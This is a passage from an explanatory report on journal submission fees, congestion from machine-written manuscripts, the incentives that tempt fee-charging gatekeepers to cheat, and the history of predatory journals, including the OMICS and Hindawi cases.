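or zero if that is negative. Here $z$ is the share of the reports that referees can supply out of all those the journal would need if every potential author submitted, and $h$ is the share of the prize that waiting already costs. The table applies the formula to an invented prize of $2,000.

| Situation | Reports available ($z$) | Cost of waiting ($h$) | Fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
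| Starting point | 60% | 25% | $300 |
| Faster decisions | 60% | 10% | $600 |
| Twice as many manuscripts | 30% | 25% | $900 |
| More referees | 80% | 25% | none |

A journal can therefore be badly congested and charge nothing, because the months its authors spend waiting take the place of a fee. The dollar figures are not recommendations. Most authors who submit to a selective journal have poor odds of acceptance, so a smaller fee would probably deter enough of them. Fourie gives no dollar estimates, because they would require data on authors' alternatives that nobody has.

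The last row shows that hiring more referees can substitute for a fee. In this example, the fee falls by $200 for each additional 10% of demand that referees can meet. According to Lawford, Lopez-Lira and Seyfi derive optimal fees and reviewing capacity for journals facing AI-driven growth in *One Prompt, One Paper* (2026).

A fee that clears one journal's queue may do little for the field as a whole. If each failed attempt leads to another with probability $r$, and there are at most $J$ journals to try, a manuscript generates on average

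$$L_J(r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{J-1}$$

attempts. With five journals and a one-in-two chance of trying again after each rejection, that comes to 1.94. If authors never give up, it comes to five. Cheap text might matter here as well, since a model can reformat a rejected paper and rewrite its introduction in minutes. If that raised the chance of trying again from 50% to 90%, the average would rise to 4.1 attempts, and the reviewing load would more than double without a single new manuscript.

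Whether a fee reduces that load depends on what the deterred author does next. Suppose two journals would reject a paper and a third would accept it. If the author skips the first journal because of its fee and starts with the second, referees review the paper twice instead of three times. If the author instead starts with an equally selective journal that is free, referees still review the paper three times, and the fee has only moved the first review to another journal.

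Publishers sometimes weaken a submission fee's deterrent effect by waiving it for a second attempt. According to *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025), Elsevier lets authors transfer a rejected paper to another of its journals without paying a second submission fee. The referees' reports go with the paper, which may save some work.

### What gatekeepers charge

In July 2026, Fourie also checked the submission fees of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited submissions. An AI agent searched each journal's author guidelines, submission site and publisher's pages and saved the text it relied on. A second automated search covered 146 entries and, for five of them, gave a different answer from the first about whether there was a fee. Fourie then checked those five and a sample of the others by hand, and corrected two classifications and three amounts.

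In the census, 113 journals (22.6%) charge a fee, with a median of $143. Fees are heavily concentrated among the top journals, with 34 of the first 50 charging (68%), compared with one of the last 50 (2%). The search turned up no mention of a charge at 337 journals. Fourie counts these as having no fee, so the true share could be a little higher. Seven more journals were unclear, and counting them all as charging would raise the share to 24%.

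Fourie could match 66 of the journals to a list from 2019. Of these, 23 had raised their fee in the same currency, one had lowered it, two had dropped it and one had introduced a fee. The rises partly reflect inflation. The *European Economic Review* went from 100 to 125 euros, which may be little or no increase in real terms. The matched journals provide no evidence that many journals introduced fees in response to language models, but the 2019 list is a poor source on journals that had no fee then.

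Papers that the top journals reject or deter move to lower-ranked journals, hardly any of which charge a submission fee. If the fast growth that Dahl found at ScholarOne's smallest journals is real, the least protected journals may be receiving the most new submissions.

Some journals and conferences have introduced submission fees more recently. *Management Science*, a leading business journal, began charging in August 2025, according to the *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) from INFORMS, the society that publishes it. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, charges for some papers under a rule on its website, which Tiwari (2026) quotes in *AI-generated conference submissions*. *JPAM Membership Requirement*, from the policy researchers' association APPAM, announces a fee at the association's *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*.

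| Gatekeeper | Fee per submission | Who pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *Management Science*, from August 2025 | $79 | Members; authors in low- and lower-middle-income countries; anyone who ticks a hardship box |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | $100 | Papers whose authors appear on no other submission |
| *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, from June 2026 | $100 ($40 for students) | Members; authors in low-income countries; hardship cases, one by one |

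*California Management Review* followed on 1 September 2026. Lawford reports that the journal cited a sharp increase in manuscripts as a reason and said its existing submission limits had not been enough.

Only some of these fees were meant to reduce submissions. INFORMS wanted its fee to pay for checking authors' data and code, and said it did not expect the fee to discourage anyone. APPAM's submissions had nearly doubled since generative AI became widely available, and it hoped a fee would deter low-quality papers. It also needed the money because its royalties from the journal's publisher were falling.

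The exemptions matter more than the amounts. A member of INFORMS or APPAM can submit any number of papers for the price of a year's membership, so the fee doesn't restrain members who submit a dozen. *Econometrica*, by contrast, charges its members $125 for each paper. IJCAI-ECAI charges $100 per paper but exempts anyone who submits only one. A second paper therefore adds $200 to the bill, because the first loses its exemption, and each further paper adds $100.

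Economists disagree about whether many more journals will have to charge. Scott Cunningham predicted that easily produced papers would push up submission fees, because editors would struggle to tell good papers from bad and would have to ration submissions by price. Joshua Gans replied in March 2026 that experienced researchers can still recognise quality quickly, and that papers written without human judgement lack it. The rejection rates at *Organization Science* support Gans's first point, but his second is less certain because the models are improving so fast. According to Velikov's summary of Cunningham's reply, *Claude Code 32*, Cunningham accepts that journals may adapt in the long run but worries about how they will cope until then.

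### Whether submissions fall

The obvious test is to count submissions before and after each new fee and to track where the missing papers went. Nobody seems to have published such counts for any of these four. *Management Science* has now charged for more than a year, so its records could be used to measure much of the fee's effect. The conference's numbers would be harder to interpret, because IJCAI and ECAI are normally separate events but were held jointly in 2026.

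The best available estimate comes from an older paper, *Submission demand in core economics journals* (2016), which compared submissions and fees in 2008 and 2013. It found that a fee $100 higher could reduce a journal's submissions by up to 36 a year. Azar's average top-five journal received about 630, so losing 36 would be a fall of about 6%. To undo growth of 42%, a journal would have to lose 30% of its submissions. At that rate, its fee would have to be roughly $500 higher.

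This extrapolates far beyond two years of data, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Authors in 2013 had spent months on each paper, so a fee added little to what they had already put in. People sending papers that cost $5 to produce and have little chance of acceptance may be much quicker to give up. On the other hand, the study measured how authors choose among journals, so some of the 36 papers probably went elsewhere, and the field's referees may have had to read them anyway.

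Magnac and He ran a field experiment outside publishing, in a real matching market where applicants and programmes rank each other and a procedure pairs them off. A low application cost reduced the number of applications that programmes had to screen without making the matches worse. This is encouraging, given the common fear that any cost drives away good applicants along with bad ones. But those applicants were choosing among programmes they might actually attend, and they could not quickly create large numbers of additional applicants.

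### Money and confidence

The main objection to fees is that they select for things other than quality. An author compares the fee with $pV$, and two authors with equally good papers can reach different answers. One may have a grant that pays the fee, or may rate their paper more highly. Fourie likewise argues that a fee keeps the papers whose authors value the attempt most, and that these are the best papers only if authors with better papers value the attempt more.

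Authors are poor judges of their own chances. Lawford cites a survey at a major computer science conference where the median author estimated a 70% chance of acceptance, though the conference accepted about 25% of papers. Suppose again that publication is worth $5,000, production costs $5 and the fee is $100, so that each submission costs the author $105. An author with a 1% chance who believes it is 3% expects $150 and submits. An author with a 5% chance who believes it is 2% expects $100 and doesn't submit, so the journal receives only the worse paper. Overconfidence would do less damage if it affected all authors equally, because the journal could set a higher fee and still keep the better papers.

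Differences in wealth between authors can do more harm as each author has more papers to submit. Lawford models authors who each have a number of possible papers, and calculates the fee that would hold total submissions to what the journal can review. Suppose that every author has eight papers, the journal can review an average of two per author, and half the authors feel any given fee twice as strongly as the rest. The fee that brings the average down to two keeps the more sensitive half out completely, though their papers are just as good, while the others submit four each. The exclusion is total only because the model caps a paper's value. Without a cap, the poorer authors would still occasionally have a paper worth the fee.

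Fourie reports that Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan (2023) found that submission fees narrow the range of journals open to accounting and finance researchers with fewer resources. Fees in those two fields have long been much higher than in economics, so a $79 or $100 fee could well have a smaller effect. The finding also does not show how good the excluded papers were, which matters for the journal's quality, though not for fairness to their authors.

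The usual reply is to waive the fee for those who can't afford it. Munger and colleagues expect that such measures can limit the inequality, and Cunningham would charge junior researchers and those in developing countries less. Waivers are already common. Fourie found 88 journals that offer them to authors in low-income countries and 18 that have student rates. But a waiver brings back some of the submissions that the fee had kept out, so the journal has to charge everyone else more to keep its load the same. Whether the average paper gets better or worse depends on the authors who submit only because of the waiver, and Fourie's data don't cover them.

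Waivers based on a country's income also miss some people who can't pay. A doctoral student in a rich country may have no research budget, while a professor at a well-funded university in a poor country pays nothing. Others have the money but can't send it. Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022, so a researcher there with an ordinary local card can't pay a foreign journal. Russia is also too rich to qualify for a low-income waiver. A general hardship waiver would help that researcher, but a discount would not.

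*Management Science* has the most generous waiver. Authors tick a box to say that they can't pay, without giving a reason, and editors and referees never learn who ticked it. According to INFORMS's *Submission Fee Waivers*, nobody verifies the claim at submission. This is kind to honest authors and suits a fee meant to raise money, but anyone willing to lie can avoid the fee, so it doesn't screen them out. *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* decides hardship cases one at a time, which is harder to abuse but takes staff time and requires authors to explain their finances to the journal that is about to judge their work.

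The people who most need a fee waiver overlap with the people driving the growth in submissions, such as newcomers, teams outside English-speaking countries and the banned senders who told Clarke they needed the money. A generous waiver therefore lets many of the extra submissions back in, and tightening it shuts out honest authors in the same circumstances.

Defenders of fees can fairly reply that free submission also hurts some authors. A journal with no fee and too many papers still rations, usually by making authors wait, and Cotton's model suggests that waiting hurts authors without tenure, who may be the same people critics of fees want to protect. A researcher whose contract ends in a year might gladly pay $100 for a decision three months earlier. But this argument holds only if the fee shortens the queue, and there is little evidence so far that it does.

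The IJCAI-ECAI exemption avoids some of these problems because it depends on how many papers people submit rather than how much they earn. Nobody has to prove hardship, and a newcomer with one paper pays nothing. Tiwari, who supports the fee as a deterrent to wholly machine-written papers, would still adjust it to the income of the author's country. Even with the exemption, a student with one paper has to pay if the supervisor's name is on another, which is common in computer science because lab heads put their names on many papers. A paper mill that lists different names on every paper also pays nothing.

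## Why does taking authors' money tempt a gatekeeper to cheat?

Authors' fees can also make the wrong decision profitable for the editors and owners who choose which papers to accept, how carefully to read them and whom to invite. Economists raised this worry early. In *The Economics of Open-Access Journals*, McCabe and Snyder (2004) asked whether open-access journals funded by authors' fees would accept weaker papers to earn more. At the time, by their count, a directory of open-access journals listed only nine in economics, and none of them charged authors.

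### Payment on acceptance

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are sound. A proper review costs $100 a paper and always determines correctly whether the paper is sound. A strict journal reviews everything, accepts the 100 sound papers and charges an APC of $2,000 for each. It takes in $200,000, spends $100,000 on reviewing and keeps $100,000. A sham journal reads nothing. Its acceptance is worth less to authors, so it charges $200 a paper, but it accepts 900 papers and keeps all $180,000.

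Reviewing accounts for half of the strict journal's price. The journal reviews ten papers for each one it accepts, so it has to charge $1,000 to break even, while the sham journal can profit at almost any price. An author comparing their websites may see only that one charges ten times as much as the other for what both call peer review.

Author fees can tempt a journal to relax its standards, even if it stops well short of outright fraud. Each unsound paper that the strict journal accepts adds $2,000 to its profit, so accepting 50 would double that profit. Graziotin, Wang and Abrahamsson (2014), in *A framework for systematic analysis of open access journals*, credit this argument to Jeffrey Beall, who kept a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers. They add that traditional publishers have a similar conflict of interest because they sell access to papers.

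### Payment on entry

Now suppose the journal charges $200 on submission, whatever the decision. The same 1,000 authors pay $200,000, and an honest journal again keeps $100,000. Its income no longer depends on what it decides, so it gains nothing by accepting a bad paper.

A journal that charges on entry gains by not reading submissions, because the author has already paid and every skipped review saves $100. An owner who accepts a few papers at random and rejects the rest unread keeps the full $200,000. Charging on entry also makes hopeless submissions profitable. A strict journal that charges on acceptance loses $100 on each one, whereas a journal that charges on entry makes $100 if it reviews the paper honestly and $200 if it skips the review. If advertising brought in 4,000 more hopeless papers, the dishonest owner would collect $1 million in total.

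| Journal | Fee | Income | Spent on reviewing | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, paid on acceptance | $2,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sham, paid on acceptance | $200 | $180,000 | nothing | $180,000 |
| Honest, paid on entry | $200 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sham, paid on entry | $200 | $200,000 | nothing | $200,000 |
| The same sham with 4,000 more papers | $200 | $1,000,000 | nothing | $1,000,000 |

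So a gatekeeper paid on acceptance is tempted to accept too many submissions, while one paid on submission is tempted to recruit too many and skip reading them. The second kind of fraud also happens outside publishing. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, reports that in January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had done 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, apparently to cut costs.

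### What keeps gatekeepers honest

Most gatekeepers want to stay in business, but cheating can pay even if it ends the journal. Suppose the strict journal stops reviewing and accepts 900 papers at its usual $2,000 each, which authors still pay because of its reputation. It collects $1.8 million, equal to 18 years of profit from honest reviewing. If everyone finds out after a year and the journal never earns anything again, cheating still pays for an owner who could earn more than about 6% a year by investing the money elsewhere. If everyone takes two years to find out, that threshold drops to about 3%.

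Thin profits make cheating more attractive. If competition pushed the APC down to $1,100, the strict journal would keep only $10,000 a year, and one dishonest year would be worth 99 honest ones. Strausz's model leads to the same conclusion. In it, a manufacturer knows the quality of its product and can either pay for an honest certificate or bribe the certifier for a top grade. The certifier stays honest only if it cares enough about future profits and charges enough to earn them. When checking is free and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe, the price that best protects honesty is 29% of what the best product is worth, while the most profitable price is 25%. Honesty is also easier to sustain when a single certifier serves the whole market, because it has more to lose.

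But Strausz assumes that buyers learn a product's true quality after using it, and that one false certificate destroys their trust for good. A journal's readers may need years to discover that a result was invented, and many papers never get a reader who checks.

A reputation for accuracy can even reduce the profit of a journal that charges entry fees. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 entry fees are for unsound papers. If the journal became known for never making a mistake, nobody would have a reason to submit those papers, and at the same $200 fee its profit would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. With the same reputation, the strict journal with an APC would see its profit rise to $190,000, because it would no longer have to review the 900 unsound papers.

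Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, study a certifier that charges a fixed fee up front. Good sellers want it to be accurate, and weak sellers want to pass for good ones, so the certifier earns most when it is thought to be fairly accurate but not too accurate. They quote a former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's, who described a deliberate effort to replace a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one. In their model, competition between certifiers helps if each seller can use only one, because good sellers pick the more accurate certifier and weak sellers have to follow them. It does harm if sellers can collect several certificates. Journals are closer to the first case, since a paper normally appears in only one, although a rejected author can try the next.

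Bizzotto and Vigier (2021), in *Fees, Reputation, and Information Production in the Credit Rating Industry*, also find a drawback to upfront fees. In their model, a rating agency has a stronger long-run incentive to investigate if it is paid only for favourable ratings than if it is paid whatever the rating. Charging authors at submission instead of acceptance may therefore give a journal less reason to read carefully, even though it removes the reward for accepting papers.

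Readers who pay are another restraint. Maddi (2021), in *Game theory and scholarly publishing*, sets out a formula by Besancenot and Vranceanu for the income of a publisher that takes money from both sides:

$$R = \varphi c + (1-\varphi)\,E[\theta \mid T]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the share of authors who pay to make their papers free to read, $c$ is the APC, and $E[\theta \mid T]$ is the quality that readers expect from the remaining papers, which they pay to see. If expected quality falls, so does subscription income, but the income from each APC stays the same. The formula assumes this link between quality and subscription income. In practice the link is probably loose, since a library that buys hundreds of journals in one package can't easily punish a single bad one.

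### Deceived and complicit customers

These restraints work only if the gatekeeper has a reputation worth protecting. An owner who can close one website and open another next week escapes the penalty in Strausz's model. An owner can also take over a reputation that somebody else built. Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, describes publishers who buy respected journals and lower their standards, and fraudsters who copy a real journal's website or buy its expired web address. A public list of these copied, or "hijacked", journals had 380 entries in October 2025. Many of the sites disappear once noticed, which makes it hard to collect evidence.

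Predatory publishers deceive some of their customers into thinking they are paying a real journal for a real review. The editors of *International Development Planning Review*, which charges authors nothing, learned that something was wrong when people began writing to them about fees. Deceived authors can lose more than money because, according to Graziotin and colleagues, they sign their copyright over to the publisher and then can't withdraw the paper when they recognise the fraud.

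Other customers are complicit. They want to publish without scrutiny, because a promotion committee or a funder will count the publication without reading it. They are paying for the kind of three-day acceptance that should alarm a deceived author. This cheats the employer, the funder and anyone who relies on the paper. Some authors presumably fall in between, and suspect that nobody read their work but prefer not to ask.

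Suppose a newspaper reveals that the sham journal reads nothing, and all 100 authors with sound papers leave. The other 900 remain, and if they are complicit, the journal can accept all their papers and still make $180,000. They will leave only when their employers stop counting the certificate. Orduña-Malea expects fake journals to last as long as researchers feel compelled to publish.

### Certificates that reveal very little

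A gatekeeper can also profit from a certificate that is truthful but tells buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models sellers who know the quality of their goods and a certifier that inspects the goods and chooses what to tell buyers. Under a range of conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can capture a large share of the gains from trade. Sellers pay for this certificate because buyers would take the lack of one as a bad sign. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn.

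After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators blamed rating agencies' fees for inflated ratings, and the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front. In *The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2024) prove that, in a standard model, requiring certifiers to charge up front changes neither their maximum profit nor whether goods get sold. A certifier sets both its fee and how much the certificate reveals, so it can make up for a restriction on the fee by changing how much the certificate reveals.

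In the running example, suppose a paper is worth $2,000 to its author if readers know it is sound, and nothing if they know it is unsound. A journal paid on acceptance identifies the 100 sound papers and collects $2,000 for each. A journal paid on entry can charge all 1,000 authors $200 and give every paper the same certificate. Readers know that one certified paper in ten is sound, so each certificate is worth $200, which is what the author paid. Both journals earn $200,000, but readers learn nothing from the second journal's certificate. With only two grades of paper, the journal could also charge $2,000 on entry, and anyone with an unsound paper would stay away. With many grades, no single fee suits them all, and the journal has to give some different grades the same certificate to earn as much.

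This result depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one certifier, sellers know their own quality, buyers correctly work out what a certificate is worth on average, and the certifier applies the rule it announced. Pollrich and Strausz deliberately leave out cheating by the certifier, so their proof doesn't show that the timing of payment is harmless for journals. They also count the outcome as efficient if every good finds a buyer who values it at least as much as the seller does. But a doctor needs to know which trials are sound, so a certificate shared by one sound trial and nine unsound ones is of little use, whatever its price.

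### How a certificate becomes worthless

Good authors can also leave a journal that endorses too much bad work. Bichler and Gopal model authors of genuine papers who choose between a journal and an alternative, such as a website that runs automatic checks. The journal's endorsement is worth more to them when more of the endorsed papers are genuine. That share is

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{N + \psi Z}$$

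where $N$ is the number of genuine submissions, $Z$ is the number of worthless ones that reach reviewers, and $\psi$ is how often reviewers endorse a worthless paper relative to a genuine one. When some genuine authors leave, $\gamma$ falls, the endorsement loses value for the rest, and more of them leave. Worthless papers also make everybody wait longer.

Bichler and Gopal work through a case in which reviewers endorse worthless papers as often as genuine ones ($\psi = 1$). Scaled up to 1,000 potential authors of genuine papers and a journal that can review 1,500 papers, it gives these results:

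| Worthless papers | Genuine papers | Genuine share of endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 970 | 91% |
| 400 | 730 | 65% |
| about 680 | about 290 | about 30% |
| slightly more | none | none |

The decline is gradual until about 680 worthless papers and then sudden. A journal can also collapse earlier if something scares off its good authors. With 400 worthless papers, if genuine submissions ever fell below about 65, they would keep falling to zero, and the authors would not return when the scare was over. With 100 worthless papers, this would happen only if genuine submissions fell below about 11.

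The model covers a single journal and holds reviewers' error rate fixed. This version also fixes the number of worthless papers. In reality, authors who left one journal might move to another. The journal survives in another of Bichler and Gopal's examples, where the number of worthless papers rises but levels off below 200. If reviewers never endorse worthless work, the journal can still become congested, but it can't collapse in this way.

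Everyone in the model is honest, so reviewers' mistakes alone are enough to ruin a journal. A sham journal that accepts everything has the highest error rate from the start. The model also leaves out the publisher's income, and a publisher can still collect fees from complicit authors for a certificate that is worthless to readers.

Economists call a state an equilibrium when nobody gains by changing course alone. The credible journal and the collapsed one both qualify, but the slide from one to the other does not, and "tipping" describes it better. In most of these models, equilibrium also requires people's beliefs to be correct. Deceived authors are mistaken about what they are buying, so a business that depends on them has to keep finding new victims or new names. Complicit authors know what they are buying, so trade with them can last. Stolper, for instance, models a certifier that keeps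 issuing inflated certificates in equilibrium.

### What cheap machine text changes

Suppose language models add 1,000 unsound papers to the original 1,000, so that only 100 of the 2,000 are sound. The strict journal still earns $200,000 from APCs but now spends all of it on reviewing. To keep $100,000 as before, it has to raise its APC to $3,000, so authors whose papers are sound pay for the rejection of everyone else's. The sham journal, if it still accepts nine papers in ten, doubles its profit to $360,000.

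During the flood, an honest journal that charges $200 per submission collects $400,000, spends $200,000 and keeps twice as much as before. The people who send the extra papers pay for their own reviews, which is an advantage over an APC, but the journal now has a financial reason to want more of them.

Machine text also makes a bogus publication cheaper for the author. At the production costs in the previous section, a paper that took $500 of work and a $200 fee used to cost its author $700. If a model writes it for $5, the total is $205. Fraud also becomes harder for deceived authors to spot. A missing referee's report used to be a warning sign, but a sham journal can now generate a plausible one for a few cents.

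Honest reviewing may get cheaper too. In the original example, the strict journal would earn more than the sham if a proper review cost less than $20. Bizzotto and Vigier show in an online appendix that up-front fees serve society better than fees for good ratings when checking is cheap enough. But reviewing will still cost something as long as experts have to judge importance. And with 2,000 submissions, even if reviewing were free, the strict journal would earn $200,000 and the sham $360,000, because an honest journal can charge only for the sound papers it receives.

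## How did author-pays publishing produce predatory journals?

A sham journal needs authors who will pay it, but for most of the twentieth century libraries paid for journals. A publisher that printed rubbish would have had trouble selling subscriptions to libraries. Many American scientific societies did charge authors by the page, but readers paid too. An impostor would also have needed a printer and a way to get copies into libraries.

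The web removed those obstacles. Academics who disliked subscription prices began running open-access journals, which anyone could read online for free. Few of these journals charged authors. *A longitudinal study of independent scholar-published open access journals* (Björk, Shen and Laakso, 2016) followed 250 of them, all founded before 2002. In 2014, 51% were still active, and only 8% of the survivors had started to collect APCs.

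Companies that wanted to publish on a larger scale needed income, and many charged authors. In *Anatomy of open access publishing*, Laakso and Björk (2012) estimate that fully open-access journals published 340,000 articles in 2011, about half of them in journals with an article processing charge (APC). In *Unveiling the Predators*, Šamárek and Martinek (2025) report that spending on APCs then rose from $0.59 billion in 2014 to $2.76 billion in 2023. They used list prices, so discounts and waivers would lower both figures.

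The change helped readers without a university library, but it also removed a check. Lius points out in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that librarians who managed subscriptions also helped to verify a journal's credibility. Nobody has to decide whether to buy a journal that is free to read. Researchers were publishing warnings about sham open-access journals by 2008.

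### Beall's list and the 2019 definition

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory" for these journals and began publishing a list of suspects in 2010. Beall worked alone, and the criteria were 25 predatory practices and some lesser faults. *How Frequently are Articles in Predatory Open Access Journals Cited* (Björk, Kanto-Karvonen and Harviainen, 2019) describes the disputes that followed. Critics objected to the criteria and to Beall's lack of openness in applying them, and some publishers sued. Beall took the list down in January 2017, though copies still circulate. The information company Cabells started its own list that year, with 65 criteria and a right of appeal, but only subscribers can see it.

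*The Evolving Ecosystem of Predatory Journals* (Jain and Singh, 2019) collects more damaging criticisms of Beall's list. Beall relied on how a journal presented itself and did not analyse its articles, and his criteria did not separate grave faults from small ones. An honest journal in a poor country could be listed for having an amateurish website.

In 2019, 43 experts from ten countries met in Ottawa to agree on a definition of predatory journals, which Grudniewicz and colleagues published. It describes journals and publishers that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and that give false information, depart from good editorial practice, lack transparency "and/or" solicit papers aggressively. The definition doesn't mention peer review, although most people think of predatory journals as ones that skip it. An outsider can rarely find out whether anyone refereed a paper,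 but can check the claims on a journal's website. Relying on visible signs makes the definition very broad, so a journal that reviews its papers properly but pesters academics with emails might fit it.

Lists based on such judgements disagree with one another. Šamárek and Martinek reproduce a comparison of two approved lists and two suspect lists in which 72 journals appeared on both an approved list and a suspect one. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) compared nine suspect lists using the works cited in 167,727 arXiv submissions from 2025. Florath set aside each list in turn and checked whether the remaining evidence still indicated that a matched journal was predatory. It did in 98% of matches for the best-supported list, but in none for three small lists. Algeria's national list produced the most matches, and other evidence failed to support 80% of them.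 Those matches could still be correct, since the Algerians may know of journals that nobody else has looked at, but any count of predatory journals depends heavily on which list the researcher starts from.

### How many articles, and at what price?

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested open-access journals with a fake paper about a cancer drug. It contained errors that any competent referee should have caught, and Bohannon sent versions of it to 304 journals under invented names. The paper was accepted by 157 journals and rejected by 98, and the rest had not decided or did not respond. Bohannon had picked the journals from Beall's list and from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a list of journals that meet basic standards. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ. Beall had evidently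 identified a worse group, but a DOAJ listing was a poor guarantee of proper review. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results can't show that open-access journals were worse.

Shen and Björk (2015), in *‘Predatory’ open access*, estimated the size of the trade. They found more than 11,000 journals through Beall's list and collected prices and article counts by hand from the websites of a sample of 613. Output grew from about 53,000 articles in 2010 to 420,000 in 2014, and authors paid an average of $178 an article. That comes to about $75 million in 2014, roughly an eighth of Šamárek and Martinek's figure for all APCs that year, though the two estimates use different methods and may not cover the same journals.

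A journal that does no reviewing can be expected to charge low fees, given the arithmetic in the previous section. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* (2017) compared 93 suspect journals with 99 reputable open-access ones and found median fees of $100 and $1,865, respectively.

Florath still cited Shen and Björk's totals in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has produced a better count since. Growth has not continued everywhere. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (Watson and Zhang, 2025) counted the articles in 25 medical journals from one predatory publisher and found that the number peaked at 544 in 2016 and had fallen to 298 by 2022.

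Much of this work goes unread. Björk and colleagues found that 60% of 250 articles published in predatory journals in 2014 had no citations after five years, compared with 9% of articles from journals in Scopus, a large database of vetted journals. Not all of it is bad. When Oermann and colleagues read 358 nursing articles from predatory journals, they rated 171 as poor, 169 as average and 13 as excellent, and thought about 5% could harm patients or others. Most of these papers probably harm medicine less than they harm the employers who hired or promoted people because of them.

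### Did the authors know?

Early research tended to suggest that researchers who published in predatory journals were deceived rather than complicit. Xia and colleagues found in 2015 that they were mostly young and inexperienced and came from developing countries, especially India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Later, however, Moher and colleagues found that more than half of 1,907 biomedical articles in such journals came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and Bagues and colleagues found that 5% of Italian academics seeking promotion had published in a journal on Beall's list.

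Predatory journals can fool academics. *Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals* reports a survey in which 172 academics viewed the website of a real predatory journal in a broad field they felt able to judge. Only 60% recognised it as predatory, 15% thought it was legitimate and the rest were unsure. Rank, training and publishing experience made no significant difference. Respondents were asked outright whether the journal was predatory, so an unsuspecting author who gets a flattering invitation might do worse.

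But authors who could have been fooled may still have known what they were doing. Omobowale and colleagues interviewed 30 Nigerian academics and found that a major motive was to satisfy a rule requiring international publications. Egyptian and Saudi authors in another study mentioned ease and speed. Research by Richtig and colleagues suggests that Beall's list put off fewer authors than people had assumed. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer biologist who now investigates research fraud, told Lius that the idea of authors as victims is "a bit patronizing", and added that some can't afford the APCs at mainstream journals, so an author can knowingly choose a dubious journal and still have an honest paper. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many authors were fooled and how many knew, and surveys are unlikely to supply one because those who knew have good reason not to admit it.

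### OMICS

The US government took legal action against one such publisher, OMICS, from Hyderabad in India. Jain and Singh counted 782 journals in the group, with 122,514 articles, and compared it with BioMed Central, a reputable open-access publisher. The two were hard to tell apart on the surface. OMICS's main brand named an average of 34 editors per journal, most with full affiliations and 40% in the United States. BioMed Central showed several of Beall's warning signs; for example, none of its journals gave a postal address for its office.

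Jain and Singh found differences between OMICS and BioMed Central when they checked the details. For instance, 39 OMICS journals advertised impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) from an agency whose map location was a German kindergarten. The photograph of the agency's founder showed a professor with a different name. The DOAJ listed 322 of BioMed Central's 334 journals and none of OMICS's.

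In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sued OMICS, two affiliated companies and their owner. It alleged that they lied about peer review, named academics as editors without their consent, and concealed the fee until they had accepted a paper. Authors who then tried to withdraw their work often couldn't, so they couldn't publish it elsewhere. In March 2019 a federal court in Nevada ruled for the FTC and ordered the defendants to pay $50.1 million.

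The case shows that a court can treat fake peer review as ordinary consumer fraud. But the FTC sued on behalf of deceived customers, and such a suit does little about customers who are complicit. Collecting the money from a company in Hyderabad is also much harder than winning the judgment.

### Hindawi and the paper mills

Hindawi was a legitimate open-access publisher when the American company Wiley bought it in 2021. Much of its growth came from special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme that an outside academic edits as a guest. A special issue brings in authors the journal might not otherwise reach, and each accepted paper earns an APC. Because an online journal has no page limit, Hindawi could grow about as fast as it could recruit guest editors. These editors had considerable power over which papers the journals accepted. Paper mills placed their own people, some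 under invented identities, as guest editors and referees, who then approved the mills' papers.

Wiley suspended the special issues in late 2022, retracted more than 8,000 Hindawi papers in 2023 and dropped the Hindawi name. Unlike the sham journal in the previous section, which chose to read nothing, the publisher had handed the reading to outsiders, but faster than it could check who they were. It had a reason to hurry because it collected an APC for each paper it published.

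*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared editors' records for signs of such insiders. At PLOS ONE, a large non-profit journal that charges APCs, it identified 45 of 18,329 editors. These editors had either accepted an improbable number of papers that were later retracted or publicly criticised, or repeatedly had their own papers handled by editors who had. The 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. In one cluster, editors from four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another.

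The 30.2% figure should be read with caution, because Richardson and colleagues picked out many of these editors for their retractions. A journal that catches one bad editor will go back through that editor's other papers, which concentrates the retractions further. But chance is unlikely to explain why the editors in the cluster kept choosing each other. At the ten worst-affected Hindawi journals, the same test flagged 53 editors for retractions.

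Brokers also sell authors access to journals. Richardson and colleagues followed one business, ARDA, that lists journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, about HIV/AIDS care, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Of the 39 journals on ARDA's list in 2020 that Scopus indexed, Scopus later dropped 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped and replaced them with new ones.

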